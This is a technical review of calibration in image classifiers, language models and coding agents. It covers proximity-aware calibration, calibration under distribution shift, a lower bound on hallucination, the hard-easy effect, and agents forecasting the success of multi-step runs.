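Proximity measures how close an image is to its nearest neighbors among held-out validation images, based on distances between the network's internal representations. It is close to 1 in crowded regions and close to 0 in sparse ones. The main test used only ImageNet photographs, so low proximity meant an unusual example of a familiar kind, which is a mild form of novelty.

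Researchers examined 504 public ImageNet models to find out whether proximity matters among images with equal confidence. For each model, they sorted the images into five equal groups by proximity and kept the highest and lowest groups. They drew 10,000 images from the high-proximity group and matched them with low-proximity images of similar confidence, then repeated the procedure in the other direction. If a given confidence meant the same thing regardless of proximity, accuracy would be equal in both groups.

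At the same confidence level, accuracy on unusual and typical images differed significantly in over 80% of the models, and in 72% after correcting for the number of tests. Most models were less accurate on the unusual images. The difference tended to be larger in more accurate models and in those based on transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

Overfitting may be part of the cause. For low-proximity images, accuracy was about 32 percentage points higher in training than in validation, compared with 0.6 points for high-proximity images. A network that has memorized its unusual training images can learn to be confident about them without learning to recognize similar ones.

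Temperature scaling left the difference almost unchanged, as expected, because it corrects confidence using only the score. Xiong and colleagues therefore proposed a new measure, proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE), which groups cases by both confidence and proximity before averaging the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy. For a model that sorts Yahoo questions by topic, temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.005, but PIECE was still 0.022.

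Their correction, PROCAL, also uses both quantities. One version sorts cases into bins by confidence and proximity and adjusts each score by

new score = old score + λ × (success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin).

They set λ to 0.5 because small bins give noisy estimates. For the coding agent that gives every task a confidence of 0.8, this would raise its confidence to 0.85 on familiar tasks and lower it to 0.65 on novel ones, half the correction needed. Another version, for continuous scores, estimates how common each combination of confidence and proximity is among correct answers and among wrong ones, then applies Bayes' rule.

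PROCAL worked well on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which many species are rare. It cut ECE from 0.049 to 0.008 and PIECE from 0.049 to 0.015. The gains were smaller when the test data came from a different source than the data used to fit the correction. On one such language task, PIECE fell only from 0.035 to 0.028, and adding PROCAL to isotonic regression raised ECE from 0.009 to 0.014.

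In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026) criticize PROCAL for taking account of how isolated a case is but not where it lies. Suppose an agent is overconfident in one rare programming language and underconfident in another. If tasks in both are equally isolated, they share a bin and their errors cancel again. Barbera and colleagues instead compare each forecast with the outcomes of that case's neighbors, giving closer ones more weight. On CIFAR-10, their training method reduced the average local error by about 36% and the largest by about 64%. Both approaches need labeled cases nearby, which a very novel task doesn't have.

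### Newer image models under larger shifts

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or checked on and those it handles in use. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) is a standard reference for the warning that reliable confidence can become unreliable after a shift. For several years, studies consistently found that accuracy and calibration both got worse as shifts became more severe.

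Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image models with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt, for instance, was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNet-V2, a later test set for the same classes, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones.

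The shifts raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations, though less in the newer one. Because the newer models started underconfident, a shift brought them closer to calibration. Suppose a model has a confidence gap of −0.09 on familiar images and a shift adds 0.12, leaving a gap of +0.03. If engineers first recalibrate the model on familiar images, the gap starts at zero and the same shift raises it to +0.12.

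Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016. But under the two most severe levels of image corruption, it raised the ECE of EVA, another newer model, by 0.018 and 0.034. So part of the newer models' apparent robustness comes from one error offsetting another.

These patterns may not hold for other kinds of images. On four collections of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

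Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied more realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner, tissue stain or wildlife camera location. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. For single models, adding a few images unrelated to the task to the recalibration data was the most effective step. One likely reason for the trade-off is that images with no right answer push the correction toward lower confidence everywhere, which improves calibration after a shift but worsens it on familiar data.

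Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data than models trained from scratch, and ensembles also did better on both. Recent methods designed specifically for shifts didn't necessarily improve on simpler ones. Roschewitz and colleagues tested one of these recent methods, which sets a separate temperature for each image according to its distance from its nearest neighbors.

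### Facts that appear once in training

Distance from the training data is harder to define for factual questions. A question about an obscure person's birthday looks almost the same as one about Einstein's, but Einstein's birthday may appear thousands of times in a language model's training text while the other may not appear at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum error rate for such facts from how often they appear in the training text.

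The argument concerns base models, which are language models before fine-tuning, and arbitrary facts, where no pattern connects one answer to another. Knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next one, so a model that has never seen the answer can do no better than guess. Its error rate therefore depends on how often questions concern facts missing from its training data.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate from a sample the chance that the next observation will be new. It is roughly the share of observations in the sample that occur exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

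In the full theorem, s is the share of training examples that concern facts seen once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ m − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ.

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so with s = 0.2 and 100 million examples, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ.

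The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements it assigns high probability and the share of the training data those statements make up. Ordinary training tends to make δ small. A model that answers a fixed list of questions and responds "I don't know" to everything else can avoid errors altogether, but its δ is large. The theorem therefore doesn't make errors inevitable for finished assistants.

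The proof also assumes that the training data contain no mistakes and that the questions resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. But the bound applies only to arbitrary facts, not to skills such as debugging, where practice on one program helps with the next.

A model can make frequent errors without being overconfident. A base model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates will almost always name the wrong one, but it is well calibrated because it gives that date a probability of only 1/365. Kalai and colleagues attribute confident guessing largely to what happens after pretraining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know," so a model can only gain by guessing.

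One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. If the model has a 90% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for abstaining, so it should answer only if its chance is higher. Experiments with Llama 2 support the idea, since changing the reward for abstaining changed how the model responded to unfamiliar questions.

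### New subjects and new languages

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that learn to state their confidence in mathematics stay calibrated in other subjects. The models state their confidence twice. Before reasoning, a model predicts what share of several attempts at the problem will succeed. After answering, it predicts whether that particular answer is correct. They trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on about 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on mathematics, graduate-level science, trivia and obscure facts.

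The table shows the 30-billion-parameter model's ECE with three kinds of training. In the swapped version, the model learned to predict before reasoning whether the single answer would be correct, and to predict afterward the share of successful attempts. The accuracy column is for CALIBER.

| Subject | Accuracy | ECE, rewarded only for correct answers | ECE, CALIBER | ECE, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
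| Mathematics | 0.82 | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| Science | 0.58 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| Obscure facts | 0.05 | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers had accuracies of 0.83, 0.60, 0.57 and 0.05. In every subject, its accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.99 and 1.00, as they would if it stated about 99% confidence on every question.

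CALIBER did much better, but it was still badly miscalibrated on obscure facts. Only 5% of its answers to these questions were correct, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.05 of its 0.399 calibration error, and the rest must be overconfidence. The questions are very hard as well as unlike mathematics, so novelty may not be the only cause.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER on mathematics (0.024 compared with 0.028) but a higher ECE in all three new subjects. On obscure facts, its ECE was 0.529, compared with 0.296 for CALIBER. A developer who chose between them by ECE on mathematics would have picked the version that was worse calibrated in the new subjects.

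In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) studied shifts in language as well as subject. Their method, BASC, does not need to be given correct answers. It samples two responses to each question, records whether they agree, and trains a predictor to estimate the chance of agreement from the language model's internal activations. After recalibration on further pairs of responses, the predictor can estimate confidence from a single response.

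Zollo and colleagues fitted BASC to mathematics problems in one group of languages, such as the Romance languages, and tested it on the others. Its ECE averaged 0.076, compared with 0.135 for the models' token probabilities and 0.175 for their stated confidence. When they moved between sets of general-knowledge and science questions, the figures were 0.157, 0.290 and 0.398, in the same order. In both cases, the test data differed from the data used to fit the confidence method, but the language models themselves may have seen plenty of text in every language.

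A simpler version of BASC only recalibrates the token probabilities. It worked across languages, with an ECE of 0.081, but when transferred between two sets of mathematics problems it increased ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. Relying on agreement also has a weakness. If a model far from its training data gives the same wrong answer every time, BASC would assign that answer high confidence.

### What decides the direction of the error

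The confidence gap far from the data follows from simple arithmetic:

gap far away = gap on familiar cases + fall in success rate − fall in confidence.

For Hein and colleagues' network on house numbers, the gap is 0.04 + 0.91 − 0.15 = 0.80. If an agent starts out calibrated and its confidence falls further than its success rate, the gap becomes negative. If an agent starts out underconfident, its success rate can fall somewhat before it becomes overconfident.

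If an agent's confidence drifts all the way to a default, the agent is overconfident when that default is above its success rate and underconfident when it is below. Kang and colleagues showed that training data can set the default at either extreme. They trained Llama 2 to judge whether answers were correct, using different versions of the training data. In each version, half of the answers to familiar questions were right. When all the training answers to unfamiliar questions were right, the model increasingly judged answers to new unfamiliar questions to be right, whether they were or not. When all of those training answers were wrong, it increasingly judged new ones to be wrong.

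A predictor of a coding agent's success could behave the same way. Suppose its training data include only a few runs in rare programming languages, and all of them happened to succeed. The predictor may then forecast success in another unfamiliar language, even if the agent's real chance there is 50%. If those runs had all failed, it might forecast failure instead.

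## Why confidence responds too little to difficulty

Distance from the training data is only one of many things that can make a task hard. Whatever the cause, confidence usually falls by less than the success rate as tasks get harder. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and they found it in people long before anyone looked for it in language models. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In a 1977 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, overconfidence changed to underconfidence on tests where people got about 80% of the answers right.

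Three years later, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, tested whether knowing about the error helps people avoid it. They gave 500 questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities has more people, to 12 untrained people, 15 who had earlier practiced with feedback on their calibration, and eight experts who knew the research, including themselves. Everyone chose an answer and gave a probability between 0.5, a pure guess, and 1. The researchers then calculated

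sensitivity = (mean confidence on easy questions − mean confidence on hard ones) ÷ (success rate on easy questions − success rate on hard ones).

A sensitivity of 1 means confidence changes as much as difficulty does, and 0 means it doesn't respond at all. The average sensitivity was 0.37 for the untrained group, 0.30 for the trained group and 0.60 for the experts. Practice had made people less confident overall but no more sensitive to difficulty. The experts had a mean confidence of 68% and a success rate of 75%, so they were underconfident, apparently because they tried too hard to avoid overconfidence.

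### A line with too shallow a slope

A simple model of the effect is a straight line. Imagine a coding agent that sets its score by the rule

confidence = 0.40 + 0.5 × true chance of success.

| True chance | Confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.875 | −0.075 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |

A calibrated agent that knew its chances exactly would have a slope of 1 and no constant term. With a slope of 0.5, confidence falls by only 5 points when the true chance falls by 10.

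Underconfidence on easy tasks and overconfidence on hard ones can cancel out in an overall average. If half of the agent's tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have a 65% chance, the expected success rate is 80%, and an agent whose confidence averages 80% will match it despite both errors.

Confidence cutoffs also stop working as intended. An agent told to proceed only when its confidence is above 0.7 will attempt every task with more than a 60% chance of success. With a cutoff of 0.9 it will attempt nothing, because its confidence is only 0.9 even on a task that is certain to succeed.

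This agent's scores are easy to correct because each one corresponds to exactly one true chance. Subtracting 0.40 from a score and doubling the result gives the true chance, so 0.55 becomes 0.30. Lowering every score by the same amount would not fix the problem, because the line relating scores to true chances would keep the same slope. Real scores scatter around any such line, which makes them harder to correct.

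### Eleven language models on six question sets

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting the data. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, so the results describe systems now several generations old. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six, which the researchers called chat models, were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

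Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, an overall gap of 9 points. Averaged across the eleven models, the gap varied widely between question sets.

| Question set | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic puzzles (LSAT) | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Predicting lifespans (LifeEval) | 61% | 53% | +7 |
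| Science trivia (SciQ) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT English | 82% | 94% | −12 |

Weighted by the number of questions, these figures average about 81% and 72%. Both are lower than the headline numbers, but the gap is the same. HaluEval is a weak test of the effect because the models there judged answers that others had written, and "accuracy" is just the share of those answers that were true.

Subtracting 9 points from every confidence score would remove the average overconfidence. But the models would still be overconfident by 16 points on the logic puzzles, and their underconfidence on SAT English would grow to 21 points.

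The logic puzzles were much harder for some models than for others. Four of the eleven models got 95% to 97% of them right, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the two groups, but confidence by only 16. Only 86 puzzles remained after data cleaning, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

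### LifeEval

Logic puzzles differ from trivia in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers designed LifeEval, which varies the difficulty of a question while keeping its subject and form the same. A typical question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the minimum age, or the allowed error, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

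Official US life tables give the probability of dying at each age, so the researchers could calculate the true chance that a guess g falls within r years:

true chance = Σ P(survives to age i) × P(dies at age i, having reached it), summing over ages i from g − r to g + r.

The survival probability accounts for the person having already reached the minimum age. LifeEval gives the chance of success directly, whereas with ordinary questions an evaluator has to estimate it from right or wrong answers.

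With an allowed error of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. With an allowed error of 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by only 46 points while the true chance rose by 82, or about 0.56 points of confidence for each point of true chance. On a straight line through these two results, confidence would equal the true chance at about 66%.

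Reasoning models did much better than chat models. The researchers fitted a line to show how quickly overconfidence grew with difficulty. Its slope is 0 if confidence keeps pace with difficulty and about 1 if confidence never changes. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and its confidence was about the same whether it had one year of leeway or twenty. The correlation between confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

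However, the two groups' scores overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers counted as a chat model, scored 0.19, better than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.33. Most of the reasoning models were also newer than most of the chat models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Some models may also have memorized the life tables, which are public. Another language model, acting as a judge, found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3. Few of these models' responses were free of such signs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 692 responses without them and still scored 0.18 on those, while Claude Haiku 3 had 731 and scored 0.99. Knowledge of the tables therefore can't explain the whole difference between models.

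Good results on LifeEval don't guarantee good results elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.09 on LifeEval, which is close to ideal. But in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) gave the same model 1,500 questions from each of four standard tests, and its mean confidence was 99.9% on both science and trivia. It answered 92% of the science questions correctly, but only 60% of the trivia questions. One possible reason it did better on LifeEval is that LifeEval questions state their difficulty in numbers, while trivia questions give few clues to how hard they are.

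### How noise produces the same pattern

Many psychologists doubt that the hard–easy effect reveals a bias in how people judge difficulty. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) reanalyzed three studies and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the method of analysis. The paper explains this with a model in which people report a true judgment altered by random error.

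For example, an agent might face equal numbers of tasks with a 90% and a 50% chance of success. It can tell them apart, but a quarter of the time it reports 0.5 when it should report 0.9, or the reverse.

- Sorted by true chance, the easy tasks have a mean confidence of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the hard ones have 0.6. The agent looks underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones.
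- Sorted by score, the tasks that received 0.9 succeed 80% of the time and those that received 0.5 succeed 60% of the time. Now the agent looks overconfident when its score is high and underconfident when its score is low.

Recalibration changes 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.6, which makes the scores perfectly calibrated overall. But it also makes confidence respond even less to difficulty. Mean confidence becomes 0.75 on the easy tasks and 0.65 on the hard ones, so the error in each group grows from 0.10 to 0.15.

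The same thing happens with any calibrated score that doesn't fully distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. If we fit a line that predicts the score from the true chance, its slope is

slope = 1 − grouping loss ÷ variance of the true chances.

This follows because the variance of the true chances is the variance of the calibrated scores plus the grouping loss. In the example, the true chances have a variance of 0.04 and the grouping loss is 0.03, so the slope is 0.25. The slope reaches 1 only if the grouping loss is zero. A calibrated agent with imperfect information should therefore show a hard–easy effect, and stretching its scores to remove the effect would make them less accurate.

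The limits of the confidence scale also make confidence respond less to difficulty. An agent that is certain to succeed can't report more than 1, so any error in its report can only lower its stated confidence. On the scale from 0.5 to 1 that psychologists often use, errors at the two ends pull confidence toward the middle, at 0.75. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) points out that this is close to the success rate at which people switch from overconfidence to underconfidence.

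### Groups formed from outcomes

An evaluator can also create the effect by using the agent's answers to decide which tasks are hard. For example, an agent might report 0.7 confidence on each of 1,000 tasks and have a 70% chance of success on every one. It attempts each task twice, and the evaluator sorts the tasks by the number of successes.

| Successes in two attempts | Expected number of tasks | Confidence | Success rate | Gap |
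|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ("easy") | 490 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 1 ("medium") | 420 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 0 ("hard") | 90 | 0.7 | 0.0 | +0.7 |

All the tasks in the table are equally difficult and the agent is perfectly calibrated, yet the table appears to show a strong hard–easy effect. On a third attempt, the agent would succeed at about 70% of the tasks in every row. The apparent effect comes from using the same results both to label a task as hard and to measure overconfidence on it.

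Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* proves that, across a series of tests, overconfidence falls as accuracy rises whenever mean confidence varies less than accuracy. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect. Luck alone makes accuracy vary from one test to the next, so the effect appears even when someone gives the exact probability of being right on every question. It also appears when someone's confidence has nothing to do with the questions. Merkle concludes that the effect can't be used to tell how good a judge is.

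The 1977 study had this flaw because it counted a question as easier if more of the subjects got it right. In 1980, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wrote that this exaggerates the effect, so they set the difficulty of each question in advance. For a question about two cities, they divided the larger population by the smaller and called the question easy if the ratio was above 1.84. The sensitivity of 0.37 for untrained people comes from this design, so luck in the answers can't explain it.

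Juslin and colleagues instead corrected existing results. In 17 data sets from their own laboratory, confidence rose by 0.37 points for each point of accuracy. When they used half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence, the figure rose to 0.58. A further correction for the ends of the scale brought it to 0.80, which they could no longer distinguish from 1. They warn that errors may build up when corrections are combined.

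The choice of questions matters for the same reason. Juslin and colleagues compared 35 results from tests with randomly chosen questions, such as pairs drawn from all the countries in the world, with 95 from tests whose questions were chosen in other ways. Mean confidence was 73% in both, but accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the others. If a test author favors questions people tend to get wrong, the test will show overconfidence that those people might not have in everyday life.

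The weakest model in Ghosh and Panday's experiment, Kimi K2, was also the most overconfident. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves. But three of the four models had a mean confidence of 96% or more, and if a model reports nearly 100% confidence on every question, its overconfidence is roughly its error rate. Kimi K2's accuracy was also only 6.6% on a four-option test, where guessing would give 25%, which suggests a fault in how the researchers collected or scored its answers.

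LifeEval avoids the problem of outcome-based groups. The allowed error is part of the question, and the true chance comes from life tables, so luck can't make a question look hard. Noise and the ends of the scale may still contribute to the shallow slope, and the researchers consider noisy confidence the simplest explanation. But the slope is a real property of the scores and would appear again if someone repeated the test.

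Evaluators should form groups using only information known before the outcome, such as a task's programming language or a file's length. If they use past success rates to measure difficulty, they should calculate those rates from one set of attempts and measure the confidence gap on another.

### What the objection leaves standing

The statistical objection is a good reason not to infer a bias in reasoning from a shallow slope alone. But for a user who has to act on the score, the error on hard tasks is the same whatever its cause. If someone asks a model to predict a lifespan to within a year and the model reports 34% confidence, the answer has about a 10% chance of being correct.

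The remedy depends on the cause. If the confidence scores follow a line like 0.40 + 0.5 × true chance with little scatter, recalibration on past results can restore the right slope. If the slope is shallow because the agent can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, the correction also needs an advance sign of difficulty. On LifeEval, a correction that took the allowed error into account could lower confidence to about 10% on one-year questions and raise it to about 92% on 20-year questions.

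Difficulty also makes it harder to tell whether one agent is better calibrated than another. From their results on easy and hard questions, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated the success rate at which each group would be neither overconfident nor underconfident. It was 78% for the untrained group, 63% for the trained group and 58% for the experts. The trained group had the best calibration score on the full test, but it answered 67% of the questions correctly, close to its 63%, so the test may have happened to be the right difficulty for that group.

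## Agents that act over many steps: predicting success before, during and after a run

An evaluator can immediately check a language model's answer to a single question, but an agent may take fifty actions before anyone learns whether its run has succeeded. Its confidence must therefore account for future actions, tool results it hasn't seen yet, and any mistakes it has already made. Tools add further uncertainty because a search may return outdated pages and two sources may contradict each other.

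Agents often make their first mistake early in a run. Lin and colleagues ran two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps per run. ALFWorld includes a planner that finds the remaining steps to the goal, so the researchers counted a step as an error if it lengthened the remaining plan. In runs with at least one error, the first came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. At that step, both models gave their action a confidence of about 0.85.

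In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later recovered, meaning that the remaining plan became as short as it had been before the error. But only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to undo the damage. A confidence score that drops only at the end of such a run comes too late to help prevent the failure.

### From single steps to a whole run

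Calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the run. Suppose a coding agent must understand a bug report and then edit the program. Each step succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent's confidence in each is 0.9. If the run succeeds only when both steps do, its chance of success depends on how often both steps fail in the same run.

- If they always occur together, for instance because a misread report always leads to a wrong edit, 10% of runs fail and the success rate is 0.9.
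- If they are independent, the success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- If they never occur together, 20% of runs fail and the success rate is 0.8.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example, this is 0.81 + 0.09ρ. The range of possible success rates widens quickly as steps are added. With ten steps at 0.9 each, the run's success rate could be anything from 0 to 0.9, while multiplying the ten confidence scores gives 0.35.

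Multiplying step probabilities gives the right answer if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. A step's average success rate can differ from that chance. In ALFWorld, runs without errors so far were more likely than average to get the next step right, so the product of the average rates was too low. For Qwen, the product over the first 20 steps was 0.49, but the actual chance of getting through them without an error was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27.

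Overconfidence in the steps instead makes the product too high. If an agent gives 0.9 to each of four independent steps that succeed 75% of the time, it is overconfident by 0.15 on each step. The product of its scores is 0.66, but the true chance that all four succeed is 0.32, an error of 0.34. Lin and colleagues saw a similar increase when models answered chains of four unrelated questions. ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product. In the one set of chains where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in the steps contributed about ten times as much to the overestimate as the correlation did.

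These calculations all assume that one failed step ruins the run. Many agents can repeat a failed search or rewrite a faulty function, so the product of their step scores has no clear meaning. The alternative is to ask for the chance that the whole run will succeed and compare it with the final outcome.

### Forecasting the same run at different times

Kaddour and colleagues had one copy of a model attempt 100 software tasks and another copy estimate the chance of success before, during and after each run. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where solutions average 107 changed lines across four files. Before the run, the second copy could read the task and the existing code but could not execute anything. During the run, it saw the work completed after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterward, it reviewed the finished patch, either with an ordinary prompt or with one that told it to look for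 bugs first.

The table shows the average forecast at each stage, with AUROC, the measure of how well forecasts separate successes from failures, in parentheses.

| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the way | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
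| 75% of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Average confidence fell during the run in all three models, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within 5 percentage points of each other throughout, so a supervisor could not have used falling confidence to decide which runs to stop early. Claude's confidence fell a little further in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points).

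Claude's forecast errors also partly cancel over time. The forecasts were too high by 31 points at the first checkpoint and by 10 at the second, then too low by 10 at the third. The average error across the three checkpoints is 10 points too high, which hides the shift from overconfidence to underconfidence. Once the patch was finished, the average forecast rose back to 61%.

Seeing the finished patch didn't clearly improve discrimination. AUROC was higher before the run than after an ordinary review for all three models, but the differences are well within the margin of error. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the run and 0.42 to 0.67 afterward. A sample of 100 tasks, with 22 to 35 successes per model, is large enough to establish overconfidence of 30 points or more but too small to reliably rank the methods by discrimination.

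Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch can distract a reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the run, the model forecast a 45% chance of success because the solution required the exact name of an internal setting, which it had no way to look up. After reviewing a neat-looking patch, the model forecast 82%, but the patch failed.

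Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. Another failed patch was a one-line change that added a field to a list. An ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting review gave it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would leave the new field out of the results.

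However, a prompt that simply lowers all of a model's forecasts will improve calibration whenever most patches fail. This seems to be all that happened with GPT, whose forecasts fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones. Recalibration could have achieved the same effect with less computation. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that searching for bugs gave these two models some information about which patches were wrong, but neither difference was statistically significant.

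Combining forecasts involves a similar trade-off. For GPT, taking the lower of the forecasts made before and after the run reduced ECE to 0.32 but left AUROC at 0.57. Taking the higher forecast raised AUROC to 0.68 and ECE to 0.44.

Confidence doesn't always fall during a run. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older collection of software problems. The models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success after each one. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

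For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, but it also rose slowly on the others, and the two sets of forecasts drew closer together. Even when assessing their submitted work, only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better than they had after the first tool call. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the rest.

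The two experiments differ in their models, tasks and prompts. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and told it to consider signs of confusion. Either difference could explain why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other, so an evaluator can't know which way confidence will move without measuring it.

### Whether experience of failure corrects confidence

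Barkan and colleagues tested whether models lower their forecasts after repeatedly failing at tasks they expected to complete. They offered each model a series of nine coding contracts. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The model could still read the earlier contracts and their results, and its instructions included a warning that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

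The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems. In a separate test on the full set, every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at predicting which problems they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

For the contracts, the researchers chose problems so that each model could solve half of them, and they used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable problems. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per offer.

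At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became only somewhat less confident, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make more money.

These models profited mainly by declining more contracts, since their ability to recognize solvable problems had barely improved. The expected profit per contract offered is

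profit = share accepted × (2 × success rate on accepted contracts − 1).

A model that accepts every contract and succeeds at half of them makes no profit. If it can rank the contracts well enough that the more promising half succeed 70% of the time, accepting only those earns 0.5 × 0.4 = $0.20 per offer. Overconfidence had kept the models from using their existing ability to rank contracts.

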